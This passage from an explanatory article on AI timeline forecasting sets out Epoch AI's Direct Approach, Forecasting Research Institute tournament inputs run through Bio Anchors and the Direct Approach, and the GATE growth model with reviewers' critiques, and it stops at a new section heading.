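In early 2023, Epoch AI's Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a way to derive the compute requirement from measurements of language models, without reference to the brain. This became known as the Direct Approach. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, they objected that Cotra's six anchors spread the requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that Bio Anchors forecasts only human-level AI, so nobody can check it against smaller milestones.

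Epoch AI released an interactive forecasting model built on this method in May 2023. It describes Bio Anchors as the work most similar to its own, and the two models have the same structure. Epoch replaced Cotra's method of setting the requirement and re-estimated the growth of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency.

### From prediction errors to a compute requirement

Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that "indistinguishability implies competence". If an expert cannot tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good at writing papers as the scientists are. The task is then to estimate how much training compute a model needs to reach that point.

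A language model trains by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in text that people wrote. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Some loss is unavoidable because a writer could continue a sentence in many ways, and this part is the entropy of the text. The rest, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions are from the true frequencies of human writing. If the divergence were zero, nobody could distinguish the model's text from human writing.

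To predict the divergence from compute, Barnett and Besiroglu used a formula from DeepMind. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues there had trained over 400 language models and fitted their losses with what is now known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N^α* + *B* ÷ *D^β*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols on the right are fitted constants. As *N* and *D* grow, the last two terms shrink and the loss approaches *E*. Barnett and Besiroglu took *E* to be the entropy of human text, which makes the last two terms the divergence. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a budget of *C* FLOP fixes the product of *N* and *D*, and one way of dividing it gives the lowest loss. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives the divergence at that best division:

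*L* − *E* = 1070 ÷ *C*^0.154

The remaining step connects the divergence to a judge. Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time, starts with even odds on whether a person or a model wrote it, and updates the odds after each token. For an ideal judge, each token moves the logarithm of the odds by an amount that on average equals the divergence. If the judge stops at odds of ten to one, the number of tokens needed is about ln 10, or 2.3, divided by the divergence. People miss much of the evidence in a text, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied the number by a "slowdown factor" *s*:

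*k* ≈ *s* × 2.3 ÷ (*L* − *E*)

They called *k* the model's k-performance. For example, they imagined a chess program whose moves a grandmaster would have to watch for 250 turns to be sure that another grandmaster wasn't playing. Most games end well before that, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

Liu worked through an example for GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, with *s* set to 10. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP leaves a divergence of about 0.14 per token, so *k* is about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A typical scientific paper of 4,000 words is 27 times longer. Because *k* grows only with the 0.154th power of compute, increasing *k* 27-fold takes about two billion times the compute, or roughly 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, but it assumed 2020 algorithms, while the scaling law describes models of 2022.

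Liu estimated that a run of that size would cost 200 years of world GDP at 2023 prices and concluded that the first AGI will not be a scaled-up GPT. That conclusion assumes fixed hardware and algorithms, both of which improve every year in Epoch's forecast.

### How firm the requirement is

Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the benchmark because AI that could automate science would very likely be transformative. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens. Epoch took its range for the length a model must sustain, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, from an internal poll. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000. Another internal poll gave a median of 53 for the slowdown factor, which Epoch called perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

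With these two midpoints, the formulas above give a requirement of about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Solving them for compute shows how sensitive that figure is:

*C* ≈ (1070 × *k* ÷ (2.3 × *s*))^6.5

A tenfold error in either *k* or *s* moves the requirement by 6.5 OOM. If the two poll ranges are independent, the middle 80% of the resulting distribution is about 18 OOM wide, without counting uncertainty about the scaling law. Barnett had criticized Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20 OOM, but his own starting point was little better in this respect.

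Liu argued that experiments could narrow the uncertainty about the slowdown, *s*. Volunteers would read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a machine had written it. Comparing their stopping points with those of an ideal judge would measure *s*. Liu made a rough estimate from an online game, "Human or Not?", in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading 30 to 50 tokens, which implies a slowdown of 5 to 14. The game used several AI systems, but Liu had a usable compute figure only for GPT-4. If a slowdown of 10 is right, the compute requirement at Epoch's midpoint length rises by almost 5 OOM, because sharper judges are harder to fool.

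Epoch made two adjustments to the raw distribution. One lowered the compute requirement because Epoch considered the method's estimate an upper bound. A model whose writing nobody can tell from a scientist's must be competent at science, but a model could be competent without writing like a scientist, just as a program can play superb Go in a style no one would mistake for a human's. Epoch therefore moved the distribution toward 10²⁵ FLOP, so that each value kept five sevenths of its distance from that point. If the distance is measured in orders of magnitude, a requirement of 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP becomes about 4 × 10³¹, a reduction of more than 2 orders of magnitude. The fraction five sevenths is a judgment about how loose the bound is.

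Like Cotra's correction, the other adjustment raised the requirement because nobody had trained TAI yet. Barnett had not made this adjustment in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the post that introduced the method, and a reader noticed that the model gave a 12% chance that TAI already existed. Epoch treated the arrival of TAI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow, because cutting off all probability below 10²⁵ FLOP would leave an implausible jump there. It then updated on eight years of runs around 10¹⁷ FLOP, two around 10²³ and one around 10²⁵, none of which had produced TAI.

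One reader of the post objected to the derivation, arguing that *E* is only the lowest loss that a particular kind of model can reach on a particular data set, and so need not be the entropy of human language. Barnett agreed that the fitted value probably differs from the true entropy, partly because models can attend to only a limited stretch of text, but he did not think this was a fatal problem. Liu's comparison gives the objection some support, since the fitted *E* corresponds to 0.54 bits per character, while most other estimates of the entropy of English are near 0.8.

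Another reader pointed out that science requires observing the world as well as writing about it. Barnett accepted this too. He said he was predicting when models could reason reliably over long texts, and that he had assumed, without defending it, that this ability would lead to an economic transformation. In the post itself he said that the method would most likely be useless for forecasting TAI, although he thought existing models were probably worse.

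Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the approach and wondered why Open Philanthropy's reports had not used it. According to Barnett, Cotra had considered a version of it but dropped it because it was unclear which measure of performance to extrapolate. Sempere disliked the constant slowdown factor because judges who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it, and he thought people were more likely to misread some of the evidence altogether. He expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the scaling laws continue to hold. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for the future of AI, reported that Epoch researchers tried to replicate the Chinchilla scaling law in 2024 and found inconsistencies in DeepMind's data.

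Barnett's personal estimate of the compute requirement was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and 10⁴⁰ was a hard upper limit. One commenter ran both ends of the central range through Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and got dates between 2029 and 2044. Raising the return to software research from 1.25 to 2.5 narrowed the dates to between 2027 and 2033. A new estimate of the requirement can thus be used directly with someone else's growth projections.

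### Epoch's growth inputs and dates

Epoch AI drew nearly all its growth inputs from probability distributions, which answers Hobbhahn's objection to the fixed rates in Bio Anchors. The default values below are from October 2023.

| Input | Default (ranges cover 80%) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2023 | $61 million | Estimate for GPT-4, updated with past growth |
| Growth of that cost | 146% to 246% a year | Past trend across all significant training runs |
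| Ceiling on the cost | 0.014% to 1.5% of world GDP | Tentative judgment |
| Growth of world GDP | 0.4% to 4.75% a year | OECD projection to 2060 |
| Hardware | Projected speed of top graphics processors, plus up to 250-fold from specialization | Earlier Epoch research and an internal poll |
| Algorithmic progress in computer vision | 0.24 to 0.78 OOM a year, central estimate 0.4 | 2022 study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu |
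| Adjustment from vision to TAI | Median multiplier of about 0.66 | Internal poll |

Epoch measured or polled for these numbers itself, but two of them were close to Cotra's. The middle of the range for the spending ceiling, about 0.14% of world GDP, comes to roughly $165 billion, close to Cotra's $200 billion. Epoch also kept her idea that progress toward TAI is slower than progress on image classification. Cotra had lengthened a 16-month halving time to 24 months for her more demanding anchors, which multiplies the rate by 0.67. The median in Epoch's poll slows progress by almost the same factor. But Epoch applied it to a much faster measured rate, so algorithmic efficiency still grows by about 0.27 OOM a year in its model, against 0.15 in Cotra's.

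Spending growth changed more. At the middle of Epoch's range, spending rises by 0.47 OOM a year until it nears the ceiling, about three times the rate in the rough Bio Anchors example. With hardware adding around 0.2 OOM, the total is between 0.9 and 1 OOM a year. The largest run of 2023 used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so reaching 4 × 10³¹ takes six or seven years at that pace.

That rough sum agrees with the simulation, which gives a median arrival year of 2029. The probability of TAI is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2025 to 2084. Epoch presents these figures as what current trends imply, not as its authors' overall view. It contrasts its model with Davidson's, which represents the economic processes behind the trends. It also notes that extrapolative models like its own can overstate the chance of very long timelines.

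The result depends heavily on choices that Epoch revised within months. Until October 2023, the default growth in spending was 34% to 91% a year, based on the trend for the largest training runs. Epoch then switched to the trend for all significant runs, which it judged a better guide. At the same time, it raised its assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which had been 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. Before these revisions, the median was 2036.

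Convergence Analysis instead varied the two polled inputs to the compute requirement, using values it did not consider wildly implausible. Some of these values moved the median a few decades later. The median could not move earlier than 2025, because the model already assumes that runs of 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced TAI.

### Forecasters' numbers in Bio Anchors

Both models had taken their growth inputs from people who work on AI forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, made it possible to try numbers from outside that group. The participants were 80 superforecasters, people whose earlier predictions had proved unusually accurate, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked in teams and had incentives to predict accurately and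 to give arguments that improved other people's predictions.

Three questions in the tournament came close to Cotra's inputs. The forecasters predicted the cost of compute in the largest AI experiment, the lowest retail price of computing power, and the improvement in training efficiency on ImageNet since AlexNet. They predicted all three for 2024 and 2030, and the cost and price for 2050 as well. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the institute, Hadshar converted the answers into starting values and growth rates and ran Cotra's model with them. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

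| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (her 2022 update) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Using the superforecasters' medians as inputs moved the median date for TAI from 2050 to about 2090. The probability of TAI by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the probability by 2100 fell from 78% to 60%. Hadshar also ran the model with the ends of the forecasters' 90% ranges. The combination most favorable to early TAI gave a median around 2065, and the least favorable gave one after 2100.

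Slow growth in spending delayed the date most, followed by the slow fall in hardware prices. The forecasters' three rates add up to about 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, while Cotra's add up to about 0.39 if the requirement halves every two years. The forecasters also started from much lower spending, $35 million rather than $1 billion, and making up that factor of nearly 30 takes about five years at their combined rate.

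The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but mainly because the tournament asked only about ImageNet, so their forecast lacks her discount for transformative AI. As a check, Hadshar applied a similar discount, which lengthened their halving time to 2.7 years, and the results hardly changed.

The hardware question did not quite match Cotra's estimate either, because it concerned the retail price of a chip, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts of two to three times that large companies get. The tournament had no question about the compute requirement. Hadshar thought the forecasters were unlikely to accept Cotra's distribution for it, and noted that a much lower requirement would be compatible with early TAI even at the growth rates they forecast.

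### The same exercise in the Direct Approach

Hadshar then repeated the exercise with the Direct Approach as it stood before the October 2023 revision. She replaced the inputs for spending and algorithmic progress but not the one for hardware, because the tournament's price question did not match the hardware input that users could adjust. This time she reported the experts' numbers alongside the superforecasters'.

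| | Epoch default | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress in vision (OOM a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Growth of that cost (a year) | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| **Median date for TAI** | **2036** | **2065** | **2052** |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
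| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The superforecasters' numbers delayed the median by 29 years, and the experts' numbers delayed it by 16. Spending growth again made the largest difference, with algorithmic progress close behind. The two were close because switching to the superforecasters' numbers lowers their contributions by similar amounts. At the midpoints of the ranges, the contribution of spending falls from 0.21 to 0.04 orders of magnitude a year, and that of algorithms falls from 0.28 to 0.10 after the adjustment from vision to TAI.

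The same ImageNet forecasts implied faster algorithmic progress than the default in Bio Anchors but slower progress than the default in the Direct Approach. Epoch based its default on newer research, published after the forecasting tournament closed, that had found much faster progress than the study Cotra used. The forecasters were still using the older study. Several teams started from its 16-month trend and disagreed mostly about whether it would last. Some of the higher spending forecasts also followed Cotra's reasoning, so the outside forecasts were partly derived from Bio Anchors.

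Teams that expected low spending argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that developers were running out of text to train on. One predicted that "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla." Others thought that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the demand for bigger models. Cotra and Epoch had instead assumed that developers would put every gain in efficiency into larger training runs.

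The ranges in the table are not strictly comparable. Epoch's ranges cover 80% of its probability, while the tournament's go from the median forecaster's 5th percentile to the median forecaster's 95th. About a third of the "experts" on these questions were specialists in neither AI nor existential risk in general. The simulation's output varies from run to run, so Hadshar averaged five runs for each result.

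The forecasters did not believe the dates the models produced from their inputs. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave TAI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, and the median expert gave it 16%. With their own numbers, the Direct Approach gives 53% and 65%, and Bio Anchors gives about 35% for the superforecasters. The survey defined TAI as a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. This is less demanding than Cotra's definition, since an economy that doubles every 2.5 years grows by about 32% a year. A gap this large means that most of the forecasters rejected something more basic than the growth rates used in the models, either the compute requirement or the idea that affording enough compute leads to a transformed economy.

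Their probabilities were not very coherent, however. The superforecasters gave growth above 15% a 3% chance by 2100, less than the chance they gave it by 2070. The experts' answers had the same flaw, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. The superforecasters also gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully substitute for human labor or changes the world as profoundly.

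### Predictions for 2024 against events

The superforecasters' spending forecast was too low. They expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $61 million. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025 had looked too high in 2022, when she became less confident of it after technology stocks fell. If spending grew from $61 million at the rates in Epoch's later defaults, it would reach $370 million to $730 million by 2025, far closer to Cotra's figure than to the superforecasters'. The low forecast matters for the two experiments because the growth rates Hadshar derived from the tournament start from the $35 million figure.

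The accuracy of the superforecasters' hardware forecast depends on the estimate it is compared with. Hadshar judged that their figure for FLOP per dollar was already wrong in 2023, because an estimate by Epoch lay outside their 90% range. She found Cotra's 2022 figure closer. But the Direct Approach uses 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2023, which Epoch considered in line with what large training runs achieved. By that measure, the superforecasters' 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024 was about right.

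The forecasters also underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Across four questions about AI achievements, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology does not explain why they underestimated AI.

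*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt tracked between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of math problems. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

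Individual forecasters in the XPT and the median of all their forecasts also failed to beat a simple rule that extended each current trend. This gives some support to Epoch's use of extrapolation to set growth inputs, at least over two or three years. The institute cautions that the rule did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. It also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks, so their records to 2024 are weak evidence about whose view of 2070 to trust.

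## GATE (2025)

When Hadshar ran Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach with the tournament's numbers, spending affected the dates more than any other input. *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates the path of spending instead of taking a forecast as an input. It is an economic growth model in which an imaginary planner decides each year how much of the world's output to put into chips and research.

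GATE takes most of its account of how AI improves from earlier models, including the concepts of effective compute, compute requirement and effective FLOP gap. Several of its numbers come from Cotra and Davidson. Epoch AI had developed its own method for estimating the compute requirement in 2023, but it used Cotra's for GATE.

### The three modules

GATE's first module turns money into effective compute. Investment adds to the world's stock of chips, while 30% of the stock wears out each year. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, but better hardware only helps chips bought afterward. Buying quickly is expensive, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. With the default settings, increasing the world's compute by half in a year costs 3.75 times the ordinary price, and doubling it costs ten times.

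Hardware and software efficiency each follow a semi-endogenous growth equation of the kind Davidson had used:

growth rate of efficiency = *θ* × efficiency^(−*φ*) × (research spending)^*λ*

If *λ* is below 1, doubling research spending less than doubles the pace of progress, because researchers get in each other's way. If *φ* is above 0, each gain makes the next one harder to find. When spending grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows *λ* ÷ *φ* times as fast, so this ratio plays the same role as Davidson's *r*. Epoch chose *θ* so that the simulation starts in 2025 at what Epoch took to be current growth rates, 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. Growth then slows as efficiency nears a ceiling. Halfway to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude, growth is half the rate the equation would otherwise give.

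The second module converts effective compute into the share of economic tasks, including physical ones, that AI can do. The share stays at 10% until effective compute passes a threshold. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, reaching 100% at the compute requirement.

Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute each time they run the model, as they could in Davidson's model. Epoch allows up to five orders of magnitude (OOM) of extra running compute and treats every two OOM as equivalent to one OOM of training compute. With all five, a model trained on 10³⁰ FLOP can do what would otherwise take a training run of 3 × 10³² FLOP, but it uses much more compute per task.

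GATE divides compute between training AI and running "digital workers". A digital worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP a year to match a person on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. Epoch estimates the compute available for running AI in 2025 at 10²⁸ FLOP a year. Even if AI could already do the hardest tasks, that would be enough to run only 10,000 digital workers on them, compared with a human labor force of 3.6 billion.

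The third module combines people, digital workers and ordinary capital into world output. Tasks complement each other, so unlimited AI labor on some of them still leaves the others as a bottleneck. With the default settings and a fixed stock of capital, unlimited AI labor on a third of all tasks would raise output by 50% if the displaced people did not move to other tasks, and by 95% if they did. By default, GATE assumes that they move instantly and at no cost. People consume part of the output, and the rest is reinvested.

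### Spending as a result

The planner tries to maximize the value of all future consumption by a representative household, discounted at 5% a year. Each year it divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, and divides effective compute between training and running AI. To find the best plan, the program starts with a guess covering 160 years, adjusts all the choices at once in whatever direction raises that value, and stops when it can improve no further. It reports only the first 80 years.

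The earlier models based their spending projections on analogies, guesses and past trends. GATE's planner invests because it knows exactly how many tasks each additional order of magnitude of compute will automate, and it starts long before AI produces much.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that the best AI investment for 2025 in GATE was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. GATE's inputs include an estimate of $200 billion for actual compute investment in 2024. They explained that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and that AI would capture much of this under full automation, so reaching it even slightly sooner can justify a huge investment.

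Potlogea and Ho offered several reasons why nobody invests on this scale. AI companies capture only part of the benefit they create, investors are unsure which tasks AI will be able to do, and governments may tax or restrict the returns. They also acknowledged that investors may see something the model gets wrong, and they could not identify a main cause. A planner that owns the whole economy and is certain of the compute requirement poorly represents companies that have to raise the money. GATE's replacement for the spending forecast is the most original part of the model, but it is off by a factor of about a hundred in its first year.

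### Where the other numbers come from

Epoch AI writes in the model's documentation that, in its experience, the inputs that matter most are the compute requirement, the effective FLOP gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. The compute requirement comes from Cotra, the return to hardware research from Davidson, and the return to software research from *Estimating idea production*, a 2024 survey of research productivity by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who all also worked on GATE.

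| Input | GATE default | Origin | What Epoch did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, range 10³³ to 10⁴¹ | Cotra's distribution | Copied, with a higher central value |
| Effective FLOP gap | 55% of the distance from the largest run to the requirement, or 5.9 OOM | Davidson's concept | Re-estimated |
| Return to hardware research | 5.2 | Davidson | Copied |
| Hardware ceiling | 10²³ FLOP a year per dollar | Davidson's method | Re-estimated |
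| Compute to run a worker on the hardest task | 10²⁴ FLOP a year | Carlsmith's estimate for the brain | Copied, then raised about 30-fold |
| Return to software research | 1.25 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Re-estimated |
| Spending | Chosen by the planner | None | Replaced |

Appendix D of the GATE paper describes its requirement for full automation, 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, as "a rough central estimate from Cotra". Cotra's median was about 10³⁵ FLOP, and Davidson's was about 10³⁶. Epoch does not explain why its figure is half an order of magnitude above Davidson's, though GATE does set a higher bar than either of them because full automation includes physical work.

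The top of the range, 10⁴¹, is the median of Cotra's evolution anchor, and the bottom is just below the median of her genome anchor. The range excludes the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together received a quarter of her weight. It also excludes the 10³¹ FLOP that Davidson tried in his second set of simulations and the roughly 4 × 10³¹ implied by the midpoints of Epoch's own Direct Approach. Barnett helped set GATE's parameters, though his personal range for the requirement in 2023 was entirely below the model's default.

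Epoch assumed that current trends would add five OOM of compute in a decade, taking the largest run to about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. It expected, partly because of Davidson's report, that AI would begin automating many more tasks around then. This leaves a gap of six OOM to the requirement, or about 55% of the total distance. Because GATE stores the gap as a fraction, lowering the requirement also narrows the gap. Cotra's number therefore determines both when AI becomes useful and when it can do everything, as it did in Davidson's model.

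**Hardware.** Epoch AI took the return of 5.2 from Davidson, who had calculated it from Epoch's own data on graphics processors. In the documentation, Epoch attributes the price data to Cotra, but Davidson used her prices only for his longer series, which started in 1970. The starting growth rate of 27.5% corresponds to a doubling every 2.5 years, as in Bio Anchors.

Epoch followed Davidson in calculating the ceiling by multiplying the most FLOP a chip could get from a joule by the number of joules a dollar could buy. It used a newer estimate of the energy limit, 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision, and assumed that electricity would fall to a tenth of its price. Spread over ten years of use, the result is roughly 10²³ FLOP a year per dollar, five OOM above the 2025 level. Epoch also converted the energy limit to 16-bit precision, which needs about sixteen times as much energy per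 FLOP, but used the 4-bit figure in the final multiplication. The 16-bit figure would lower the ceiling to about 10²², which is within Epoch's stated range of two OOM either way.

Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes to 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. Epoch raised this to 10²⁴ on the grounds that the brain is very efficient, much as Cotra had raised the same estimate tenfold for her transformative model. Carlsmith's number enters GATE both through Cotra's neural network and genome anchors, which are part of the compute requirement, and as the basis for the compute needed to run a worker on the hardest task. If the brain does ten times as much computation as he estimated, both would rise.

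### A 2020 requirement in a model that starts in 2025

Cotra stated her requirement in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to the algorithms available at the start of 2025, when it sets software efficiency to 1. A FLOP in GATE therefore accomplishes more than one of Cotra's, so her requirement should be smaller in GATE's units.

Neither the GATE paper nor the documentation makes this conversion. The paper compares 10³⁶·⁵ with the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP it gives for the largest training run of the time, Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, as if both figures were in the same unit.

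The size of the error depends on how much algorithms improved between 2020 and 2025. According to Davidson, Bio Anchors assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, which gives a factor of 4 over the five years. His report published by Open Philanthropy includes an illustration in which one FLOP with 2025 software "may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software". A threefold gain every year, close to what Epoch's researchers measured for language models, gives a factor of 243. The table applies each factor to GATE's defaults, and its last column subtracts the 2.5 OOM that developers can make up by running models for longer.

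| Software progress, 2020 to 2025 | Requirement with 2025 algorithms (FLOP) | Distance from a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (OOM) | Distance left for training runs to grow (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GATE as published) | 10³⁶·⁵ | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 10³⁵·⁹ | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| Tenfold over the five years | 10³⁵·⁵ | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Threefold every year | 10³⁴·¹ | 8.4 | 5.9 |

The difference matters more because GATE, by default, limits software efficiency gains after 2025 to four OOM. At least 4.3 of the 8.3 OOM in the published version therefore have to come from more and better chips. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, chips need to supply only 1.9 OOM.

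*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update from the AI Futures Project, reports that GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters. Covering 8.3 OOM by then requires about 0.9 OOM a year on average. At that pace, Cotra's slower rate of software progress would bring the date forward by less than a year, and threefold yearly progress by nearly three years, to about 2031. These estimates are rough because GATE's compute does not grow at a constant rate and the planner would choose a different investment plan if the requirement were lower.

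An error of 0.6 to 2.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) is modest compared with the eight-OOM range for the requirement. But it always pushes the date later, and it grows each time a modeler starts a new simulation from the 2020 figure.

### Two returns of 1.25

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model use the same return to software research, 1.25. For the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson measured about 2.5 and halved it to stay in line with Cotra's slower rate of progress. Epoch AI set GATE's value independently of Cotra's rate, using a survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho that covers several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess programs. Epoch AI gives the survey's estimates as 0.5 to 3, a range whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1.2.

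The two values were therefore derived separately, but from overlapping evidence. Both draw on computer vision. Besiroglu supplied the estimates of research effort that Davidson divided by, co-wrote the survey, and coordinated the work on GATE. Epoch AI also cites Davidson's range of 0.8 to 5 in the documentation to support its default, although the midpoint of that range is 2.

The match is also partly a coincidence. The underlying measurements differ by a factor of two, and the final values agree only because Davidson halved his from 2.5 for a reason unrelated to the survey. Without that change, the models would have differed on the input that determines how strongly software progress can speed up further software progress.

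A version of Cotra's discount reappears in the starting rate of software progress. Epoch lists measured doubling times of 16 and 9 months for image classification and 8 months for language models, and chooses 16 because progress toward automating every task is probably slower than progress on a single benchmark. It expresses this rate as 70% a year, which is the growth from one year to the next. An equation like GATE's needs a continuous rate, which is 52% a year, the figure Davidson had given for a 16-month doubling. If the simulation treats 70% as a continuous rate, software starts out doubling every 12 months instead of every 16.

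It is also unclear whether GATE runs with returns of 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware. In the paper, Epoch starts from a *λ* of 0.4, an estimate for human labor in the development of the chess program Stockfish. Dividing by 1.25 gives a *φ* of 0.32 for software, and dividing by 5.2 gives 0.077 for hardware. Epoch then multiplies *λ* by 0.35, because GATE measures research in dollars and labor grows less than proportionally with spending, but it doesn't adjust either *φ*. With *λ* at 0.14, the returns in the equation are 0.44 for software and 1.8 for hardware.

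The adjustment is especially hard to justify for hardware, since Davidson's value of 5.2 already related efficiency to research spending. In the documentation, the returns are inputs set at 1.25 and 5.2, with *λ* still at 0.14, which implies much smaller values of *φ*. The two descriptions cannot both be correct for the same simulation. The difference matters because, as Epoch AI notes, progress slows when the return is below 1 even if investment keeps rising.

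### Growth, and what reviewers made of it

At the launch, the *GATE* team highlighted three results. Investment in global compute supply might exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the current level. Even with modest returns to research, within two decades the economy could have enough effective compute to automate most tasks. During that period, the world economy would grow at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of 3% a year.

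In GATE, economic growth speeds up well before AI can do everything. Potlogea and Ho found that growth exceeded 20% a year once AI had automated about 30% of tasks, but exceeding 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, required automating 50% to 70% of them. In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they called extremely unlikely.

GATE includes three optional additions meant to slow the model down. The first cuts the planner's perceived return to research, because companies do not capture all the benefits of their discoveries. The second makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever automate more than 30% of tasks, and the third prevents displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three, the economy still grew by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and growth still became explosive around full automation. Adding only the first two lowered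 AI investment in the first year from 24% of world output to about 15%. The growth result is therefore more robust than the spending figures, at least to the changes tested. These results are not a test of the compute requirement, because every version assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task.

Epoch also commissioned outside reviews. In one, published on its site, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for distinguishing hardware improvements, which benefit only new chips, from software improvements, which benefit all of them. To his knowledge, no earlier economic model had done so. His main reservation was that GATE uses a single constant for how well human and AI labor complement each other. An AI that handles routine tasks makes experienced workers more valuable, but a better one may supervise or replace them, and he thought such changes could significantly alter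 the predictions. He also doubted that companies necessarily invest too little in AI research, since they ignore both the risks and the benefits it creates for others.

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected from the other direction. He thought GATE made "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. He ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario and found it much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He also had trouble seeing what GATE added to Davidson's model, and he noted that GATE sets aside no compute for research experiments.

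The equations support much of this objection. In Davidson's model, AI does a growing share of the research itself, while research in GATE depends only on spending. AI speeds up research in GATE by making the world richer and by raising the return on further investment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* groups the two together as models that divide AI research into tasks and forecast their automation, but the GATE paper explicitly avoids tracking human and AI research labor. Potlogea and Ho acknowledged that GATE cannot produce the rapid software improvement without matching economic growth that Davidson thought more likely than not. In GATE, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000%.

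Epoch AI states in the documentation that GATE's outputs are not its own forecasts. They depend on the assumptions and parameter values, and Epoch considers the qualitative patterns far more reliable than the numbers. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* still listed calibrating the model with real-world data as future work. The 2034 date therefore follows from GATE's default inputs, including a requirement dating from 2020, and Epoch has not endorsed it as a prediction.

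## Replacing the copied growth rates with measured ones

Epoch AI took GATE's compute requirement from the 2020 report, but by 2025 it also had five years of data on the growth of effective compute, the other half of the calculation. Forecasters could use this data to check the growth rates that Cotra had projected and Davidson had partly copied, and to rerun the older models with measured rates.

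### Cotra's revision in 2022

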